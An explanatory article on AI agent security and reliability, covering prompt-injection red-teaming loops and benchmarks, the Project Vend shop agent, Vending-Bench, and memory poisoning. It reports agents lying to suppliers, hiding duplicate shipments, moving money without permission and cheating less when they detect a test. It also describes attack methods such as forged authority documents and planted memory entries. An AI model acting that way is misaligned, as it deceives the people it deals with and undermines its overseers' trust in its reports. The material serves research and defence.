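OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked the attacks by how often they worked, trained the new model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Each new model can serve as an opponent for the next attacker, so the full loop runs over several generations of models. OpenAI had already used earlier attackers this way for some months.

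According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the person chatting with the model tries to override the developer's instructions. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best model OpenAI had released four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but on Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports that Sol's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the improvement did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

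Sol did less well on tests the researchers chose to be difficult. These tests used some collections of tasks, the whole field of agentic coding and the strongest attacks, all of which the researchers had left out of its training. Its success rate as a defender on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The researchers found no genuine failures on the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, but those attacks were older and aimed at earlier models.

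### One attempt or fifteen

An agent that reads web pages and email mostly has to resist indirect injections, which arrive in third-party material. OpenAI added results for indirect injections to its system card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attempts worked on Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct ones.

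Results from an outside benchmark seemed much worse. The security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a late July post on his blog, Schneier on Security. Attackers had a 20.0% chance of hijacking Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

The figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, built the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and other AI developers. People competed to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios, and succeeded by getting a model to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or making an unauthorized payment. The benchmark includes 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

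These results are compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI's 0.05% is for direct injections, while every attack in the benchmark is indirect. Sol's failure rate for a single indirect attempt is 3.1% in the benchmark, close to OpenAI's 3.77%. The benchmark's 20.0% is higher mainly because the attacker gets 15 tries.

If every attempt had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

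1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 3.1% and k = 15, the formula gives 38%, nearly twice what the benchmark found. It overestimates because scenarios differ in how easy they are to attack. An attacker may succeed within a few tries in a weak scenario and still fail after hundreds in a strong one. The table compares the measured result for Sol with two invented models, each tested on ten scenarios.

| | Average success per attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
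|---|---|---|
| Ten scenarios, each with a 3.1% chance | 3.1% | 38% |
| One scenario with a 31% chance, nine with none | 3.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark | 3.1% | 20% |

The average success rate per attempt therefore doesn't determine how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. Anthropic's tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, are a real example. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario against Opus 5. Its success rate per attempt was almost the same when the model was writing code (0.56%) as when it was operating a computer through the screen (0.54%). But Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with 1 of the 14 on-screen ones.

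The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who gets one chance to place an instruction in a document faces roughly the single-attempt rate. Someone who can keep emailing the same agent gets closer to the rate for many attempts, unless failed attempts lead to detection. Anthropic says its tests deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact task and each attempt risks detection.

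The number of attempts doesn't explain everything. On the benchmark, Sol was hardly better than its predecessor GPT-5.5, which attackers hijacked within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, each new model had been clearly harder to attack than the last. The three GPT-5.6 models also came out in opposite orders in the two tests:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | Outside benchmark, within 15 attempts |
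|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

A likely explanation is that training against GPT-Red taught these models to resist its attacks more than attacks from other sources. This remains an inference because the tests also used different scenarios. It would fit what malware researchers found when their detectors did well on familiar malware families and badly on new ones.

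Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, but Sol did even worse in a later evaluation that OpenAI published. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports Gray Swan's results on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI also trained with the GPT-Red method. The 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% because the sets of attacks differ.

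In OpenAI's own indirect tests, the failure rate per attempt fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, while the rate on the outside benchmark fell only about threefold. The two factors needn't match exactly, because OpenAI's tests count single attempts and the benchmark counts groups of 15, but a gap this wide again suggests that a model improves most against the attacker it trained with. These figures are one version behind, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied the next Astra in November.

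Tests with a fixed set of attacks also lose their value as models improve. On one of OpenAI's older tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 65% of injections and GPT-5.5 resisted 100%, and the company has since dropped the test. A perfect score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites 2025 research in which attackers who adapted to their target broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

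### When more attacks make a weaker defence

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether a company that trains a model on its attacker's successes benefits from having more of them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes their results. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that were new to both.

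| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining (worst of three attacks) | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith looked like the stronger tool by any count of successes, but training on its attacks gave the weaker defence.

The researchers think repetition explains at least part of this. Once an attack tool finds an approach that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have a check meant to enforce variety, but it compares the wording of attacks, so a tool can pass it with superficial edits such as changing the capitalization. The agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks and learns little about others. By the researchers' measure, new attacks added little variety to either collection after the early part of the tools' training.

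The test used only 40 tasks. If the two copies were equally robust, a difference of eight or more tasks would still occur by chance about one time in ten, assuming the tasks are independent. The researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so attack success rates were far higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The smaller collection gave the better defence in three of the four set-ups they tried, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

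One remedy is a system called PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it hasn't used before. Rewording an old attack earns no bonus. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Agents trained to resist attacks by standard methods can instead learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's work undone.

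On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents, ready-made injections worked on PIPETTE-trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%). Without any attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. These are good results, but they reflect both the more varied attacks and the new check before each action, so they don't show how much the variety contributed by itself.

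Other studies support the researchers' explanation. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite a study that compared two ways of searching for attacks. A search that concentrated on improving attacks that already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct weaknesses. One that kept looking for new attacks had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81 weaknesses, so a developer who chose by success rate would have picked the search that missed most of them.

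Damianakis and Psounis therefore propose measuring coverage, the share of known techniques with which an attacker succeeds at least once. Their tool, AUTOPI, works through a catalogue of 132 variants of 34 techniques, writes an attack for each, and revises the ones that fail. On AgentDojo, against a mid-sized open model, it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while no competing tool exceeded 65%. When the researchers had AUTOPI refine one strong attack instead, it needed fewer attempts per success but covered fewer techniques. The coverage score does not account for techniques missing from the catalogue.

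A broad search can also miss a serious weakness to one kind of attack. In a result the paper cites, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood up to 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was restricted to a single family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could use the same techniques but evidently didn't concentrate on them enough.

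Training against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis report that after early versions of an Anthropic model learned to recognise injections in tool results, they became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the chat. The attacker in a training loop therefore needs to cover both routes.

Large developers now try to encourage variety in attacks. Google's automated attacker for Gemini 4 earns rewards for new techniques but not for new wordings, according to the same paper. OpenAI relies partly on its range of defenders. If the defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker gains from varying its attacks, and no one has to define variety.

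### Limiting what an agent may do

In its account of Atlas, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It uses the loop to try to find weaknesses before outsiders do and to make successful attacks more expensive. Schneier goes further and considers prevention impossible in the general case, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A commenter on his post doubted that the paper he cites proves prevention impossible, since it is about jailbreaks. The commenter accepted that current language models may always confuse trusted instructions with other text to some extent, because they read both as one stream, but thought that other designs were possible.

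A defender has to resist every technique because an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker can also reuse that technique, since a model's weights stay the same until the developer releases an update. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page, without the attacker choosing a victim. An agent that resists 99.8% of attempts may therefore still not be safe enough to have access to a bank account.

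A company can also reduce the harm from a successful injection by setting limits that don't depend on the model recognising an attack. An agent that can read email but not send anything can't forward a user's tax documents, even if an injection persuades it to try. Anthropic considers agents most dangerous when they can both see private data and act for the user, because an attacker can then get the data out. TechRepublic recommends giving each agent only the tools and access its task requires. Ordinary program code should check every action against the user's permissions, and a person should approve payments, data exports and deletions.

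OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, read its confirmation requests carefully, and give it specific tasks. A broad request, such as to review all emails and "take whatever action is needed", makes it easier for a prompt injection to influence what the agent does.

Anthropic's browser tests show how much safeguards outside the model can help. The tests used professional testers' attacks in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic tested several models alone and then with "auto mode", which screens incoming text and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions.

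| Model (with extended reasoning) | Attempts that worked, model alone | Attempts that worked, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Differences of up to thirtyfold between the models almost disappeared once the safeguards were on. The test doesn't separate the effects of the screening and the blocked actions. In the coding tests, where Anthropic added only the screening, Shade still succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5, down from 13. An attacker who studied auto mode might do better than the testers did, as adaptive attackers have against other defences whose reported attack success rates were once near zero.

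Some limits are only instructions to the model. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask the user before acting, and tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. These tests involved no attacker and measured only the agents' own mistakes. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. An agent under attack might ignore the policy, so a payment system that requires the user's own approval is a more reliable limit.

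Limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that can't send email can't answer it, and a user who has to approve every step may start approving steps without reading them. In its GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI says that a model that does less is harder to attack, but that this isn't useful robustness. The right limits also depend on how long the agent works, because an instruction it saves in its memory during a harmless task may take effect in a later task, when the agent has more access.

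## A shop run by an AI agent for months

An agent that works on one job for weeks reads many of its own notes and old messages, along with people's replies to them. One mistake can therefore cause another days later, even if nobody retrains the model or attacks it. This happened several times in Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

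### How the shop worked

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, send emails and chat on Slack with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

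A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The shop's full history would not have fitted, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes, such as on its balance and expected cash flow. Information about its past decisions came from these notes, recent messages, and customers, who remembered what it had agreed to before.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

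### Discounts, metal cubes and Sarah

Employees soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. Other customers then cited those codes to get Claudius to lower prices it had already quoted. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. On an item that costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50, that discount turns a 50-cent profit into a 12.5-cent loss. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. The employee's criticism changed what Claudius said that day, but the next customer who asked for a favour could undo the change.

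An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius began selling "specialty metal items" and quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when it bought a large number of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Sales were a misleading signal because the low prices were presumably part of the reason people kept ordering.

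On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

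Claudius stopped claiming to be human only after working out that the date was April Fools' Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. That meeting never happened either, so Claudius gave up its false belief because of another one. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The set-up misled Claudius in some ways, but this doesn't explain why it invented Sarah.

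### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, which ran for months with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius, the agent running the shop, new instructions and better tools, such as a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It did not train a model for shopkeeping or add special defences against manipulation. Claudius could also create payment links to collect money before ordering, but a person still had to make the purchases.

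The business improved, and weeks at a loss became rare. It expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the company's offices in New York and London.

Anthropic considers strict procedures one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius often answered a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. New instructions made it research both before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. This procedure works as a correcting loop because it brings in information from outside the conversation before Claudius commits to a price or delivery date.

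Anthropic also added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

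One problem was that both agents ran on the same model. Suppose a shopkeeper misses 20% of bad deals and a supervisor also misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad deals get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, 20% do. When an engineer asked for a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, both agents were ready to go ahead. Cash had drawn up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound when another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal.

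The two agents could also reinforce each other's mistakes. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the agents had been chatting all night, sending increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful instructions eventually stopped this. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, worked out better. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of labour, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks.

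It's hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, which would have improved the accounts even if Claudius had stayed the same. The figures for Cash are the most detailed, and they suggest that a supervisor can reduce the losses it watches for while similar losses grow elsewhere.

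Claudius remained easy to fool. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's organisers had to give the job back to Cash.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. The reporters used AI to write an official-looking document in which the board suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news to Cash, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything in the machine became free. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the business went bankrupt after the reporters got it to give away its whole inventory. A supervisor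 offers little protection if it gets its information about the outside world from the agent it supervises. GPT-Red has since manipulated a similar agent at OpenAI.

### The simulated shop

Andon Labs had already built a simulation of the same job, which lets researchers repeat a run under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent ordered goods by email, and a helper agent stocked the machine and collected the cash. A formula set each day's sales based on price, variety, weather and the day of the week.

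A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time and covered up to 222 simulated days. It ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Each model did the task five times, and one person did it once, for five hours. The score was the value of the cash and unsold stock at the end.

| | Average score | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
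|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score was more than twice the human's, but it ended two of its five runs with less than it started with, and in one it sold nothing. The human did the task only once, which isn't enough to measure how much human results vary, although that person thought bankruptcy was very unlikely no matter how many times they repeated the task.

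Most failures began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. Sonnet's shortest run shows how one mistake led to the next:

1. Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and told the helper to stock the machine. The helper reported an error.
2. Sonnet wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business.
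3. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee. Since Sonnet considered the business closed, it treated the charge as theft and wrote to the FBI.
4. When the system told it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and only "a law enforcement matter" remained.

Each step makes some sense if the previous one was right. Sonnet still had most of its money, and checking the storeroom later would have solved the original problem. Other models made similar mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money without sending the goods, which had in fact arrived. It first gave the supplier 30 days' notice of legal action, and eventually one second's notice. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It then recovered and made some sales.

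A little arithmetic shows why recovery matters so much in a long run. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of a mistake from which it never recovers, it has only a 2.6% chance of getting through a year:

0.99³⁶⁵ = 0.026

If the agent recovers from nine out of ten such mistakes, the daily risk falls to 0.1% and its chance of getting through the year without an unrecovered mistake rises to 69%. This calculation treats the days as independent, but a model that has just misread one delivery may be more likely to misread the next, because it now reads its own mistaken messages too.

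Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because their memory had filled up. Each agent's context window held the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, and the agent had several ways to store notes. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than those with a smaller one.

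These results rule out a full memory as the only cause, but the memory's contents could still do harm. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its notes and never reread them, so a place to store information was not enough.

### Newer models

Agents no longer collapse so easily. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the benchmark that simulates a year of business and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The best agents keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse.

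The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) with two scores from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Every model started with $500.

| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
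| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the first Vending-Bench, which had shorter runs and counted unsold stock. But models have clearly improved on the new test too, where the earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35. Some models' results still vary a good deal between runs, by about $1,100 either way for GPT-6 Astra and about $2,100 for Claude Opus 5, according to the leaderboard.

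Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, partly because of a problem that older models did not have. It recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper, and suspected a trick when a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

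A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the task was not running a shop, but the result is a reason to check simulated results against real shops.

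### Getting better at the wrong thing

The episodes so far involve mistakes, but an agent can also do harm by learning successfully from the responses it gets. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied agents that improve their results on some measure while in use, with harmful side effects. The model's weights stay the same, but its context window now includes its earlier attempts and how well they did.

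In one experiment, an agent wrote Twitter posts and revised them over several rounds to attract more engagement. Another language model judged which versions people would engage with most, and a separate program scored how toxic the posts were. As the posts became more engaging, they became more toxic.

In an invented example, a plain post about a new bridge gets 20 clicks and 1 complaint per 1,000 readers. A sharper version gets 30 clicks and 3 complaints, and an insulting one gets 40 clicks and 12 complaints. An agent that sees only the clicks will treat each new version as an improvement and start the next round from there. A developer who tested only the agent's first draft would find almost nothing wrong. This loop can run in an afternoon, whereas GPT-4o's flattery took a round of training to produce.

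Pan and colleagues found a related problem when agents ran into obstacles. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill gets an error message because the account doesn't hold enough money. It may then move money from another account without the user's permission. The agent learns from the error message that its first plan failed, but not which alternatives the user would allow. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents over more rounds of feedback and adding unusual events such as errors.

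The nearest evidence on current models comes from Vending-Bench 2, which instructs the agent that only its bank balance counts. Claude Opus 5.5 asked one supplier for a discount and didn't get it. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying the lower prices it had asked for, and the competitor matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A note like that can lead the agent to repeat a single dishonest decision for the rest of the run.

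Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The results don't measure whether the misconduct grew over the year, so they don't replicate the 2024 experiment. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than all three of these models, so a high score doesn't require lying.

### Beyond one office shop

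Project Vend shows that some failures can happen with real customers, including ones a simulation's designers would be unlikely to think of, such as an illegal onion contract. It can't show how common these failures are, because it covered only one business. The customers also worked for the company that made the model, and many of them were trying to trick the agent. A simulation that reports only the final balance also leaves much unexplained. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, tracks how agents that manage several vending sites perform at each site and over time.

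Andon Labs has since opened a real store in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna and human employees. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), summarizing a report in *Time*, says the staff handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory, which delayed its response to the lateness. According to Slashdot, a visitor in September found no customers, and the store was losing money fast.

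Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the latest test, gave agents real money and let them choose their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. One printed funeral programmes and lost $503 on two sales. Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little on advertising. Most new businesses would lose money in their first 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence of how these agents would do over a year. Ranking by profit over such a short time also favours an agent that hardly tries, and an agent that learned from that ranking would try even less.

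## Agents that keep a memory: errors and planted entries that return

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never reread its notes in the simulated shop, but many agents now run on software that searches their memory at the start of each task and adds what it finds to the prompt. This helps an agent improve with experience, but it can also bring back a mistake weeks later in a largely unrelated task.

### How an entry returns

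Agents' memories differ in format, but most follow a cycle like the one that Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe:

1. A new task arrives, and the software looks for the most similar past tasks. An agent that answers questions about hospital records, for example, retrieves four.
2. The software adds these tasks to the prompt, along with what the agent did each time.
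3. The model follows them as examples and completes the new task.
4. The software decides whether to store the new task and its result.

Some agents store notes, preferences or rules instead of full records. A model may later merge several entries into a summary, or turn a series of successes into a "skill", a set of reusable instructions.

Suppose an agent answers a shoe shop's customers, who rate each conversation from 1 to 5.

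1. A customer demands a refund for boots worn all winter. The shop's policy forbids it, but the agent pays, and the customer gives a 5. The agent stores "worn boots, unhappy customer: refunded, rated 5".
2. Another customer complains that some old sandals have faded. The software retrieves the boots entry, the agent offers a refund without being asked, and it gets another 5. It stores this as a second success.
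3. A third customer only wants to know how to clean scuffed shoes. The software retrieves both entries, and the agent offers a refund again.
4. The agent tidies its memory and merges the three entries into a rule: "Refunds make customers happy."

Every entry is accurate, but the rule is bad for the shop. The owner pays for the refunds but doesn't rate conversations, so nothing in the memory contradicts the rule. This is a reinforcing loop, in which each round makes a refund more likely in the next.

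Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw something similar in a simulation of 100 customer conversations with Qwen2.5-72B. They gave the agent ten test questions after every ten conversations. Its answers were about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The test used only one model and ten questions, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a single event can be enough to make an agent's answers less safe.

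### Mistakes without an attacker

Xiong and colleagues compared rules for what an agent stores. They tested three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, on 1,200 to 2,400 tasks each. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Planning a car's path | Identifying network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
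| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, because the agents copied their own mistakes. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Checking results against the right answers made the loop correct errors instead of repeating them, but a working agent rarely has those answers. An easier check, by a language model, helped a lot with hospital records but left the driving agent worse off than if it had stored nothing new.

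An agent can also become less safe while it gets better at its job. Shao and colleagues ran a coding agent, based on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, through a set of ordinary programming tasks three times and had it write down useful strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced the code for 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and produced the code for 20.6%.

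In a second test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave seven leading models a new case where the shortcut was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring replies had earned good feedback told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The models took the shortcut in about 72% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the cases to make the shortcut tempting, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in real use.

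The same study looked at agents that change other parts of themselves:

- **Weights.** Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe on every test. In two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation.
- **Workflow.** A program spent 20 rounds improving the steps that an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B followed when writing code. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow wrote three answers and picked one, and it tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful.
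- **Tools.** Eight models wrote tools for harmless tasks and then had the chance to reuse them in riskier ones. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. When six models examined downloaded code with malicious parts hidden in it, even the best rejected only 7.3%. These tests have no "before" figure, so they show a danger but not a change.

Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

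Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same effect with different agents and tests. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households. The table shows, for five of their seven models, the share of harmful web requests each then carried out. For the last column, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, to check that longer prompts weren't the cause.

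| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the memories all describe how to get things done, which makes the agent more likely to act when it should refuse. But in the household tests, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses occurred mainly because the memories taught the agent the right output format, which let it complete tasks it had previously failed. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

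### Planted memories

An attacker can exploit the same cycle by planting a false entry in the memory. This is a delayed form of prompt injection, because the agent may act on the entry long after the email or web page that carried it is gone.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six current models as office assistants that pay invoices and send reports. Each model worked through simulated runs of 60 sessions and encountered 150 planted items in total. Some were instructions to copy material to an outsider, some contradicted a detail the user had given, and some supplied a detail the user had never mentioned, such as a supplier's bank account. The attacker could write some of the documents the agent read, but couldn't directly alter the model, the memory or the user's messages.

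| Model | Planted items saved | Planted items that later caused a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% |
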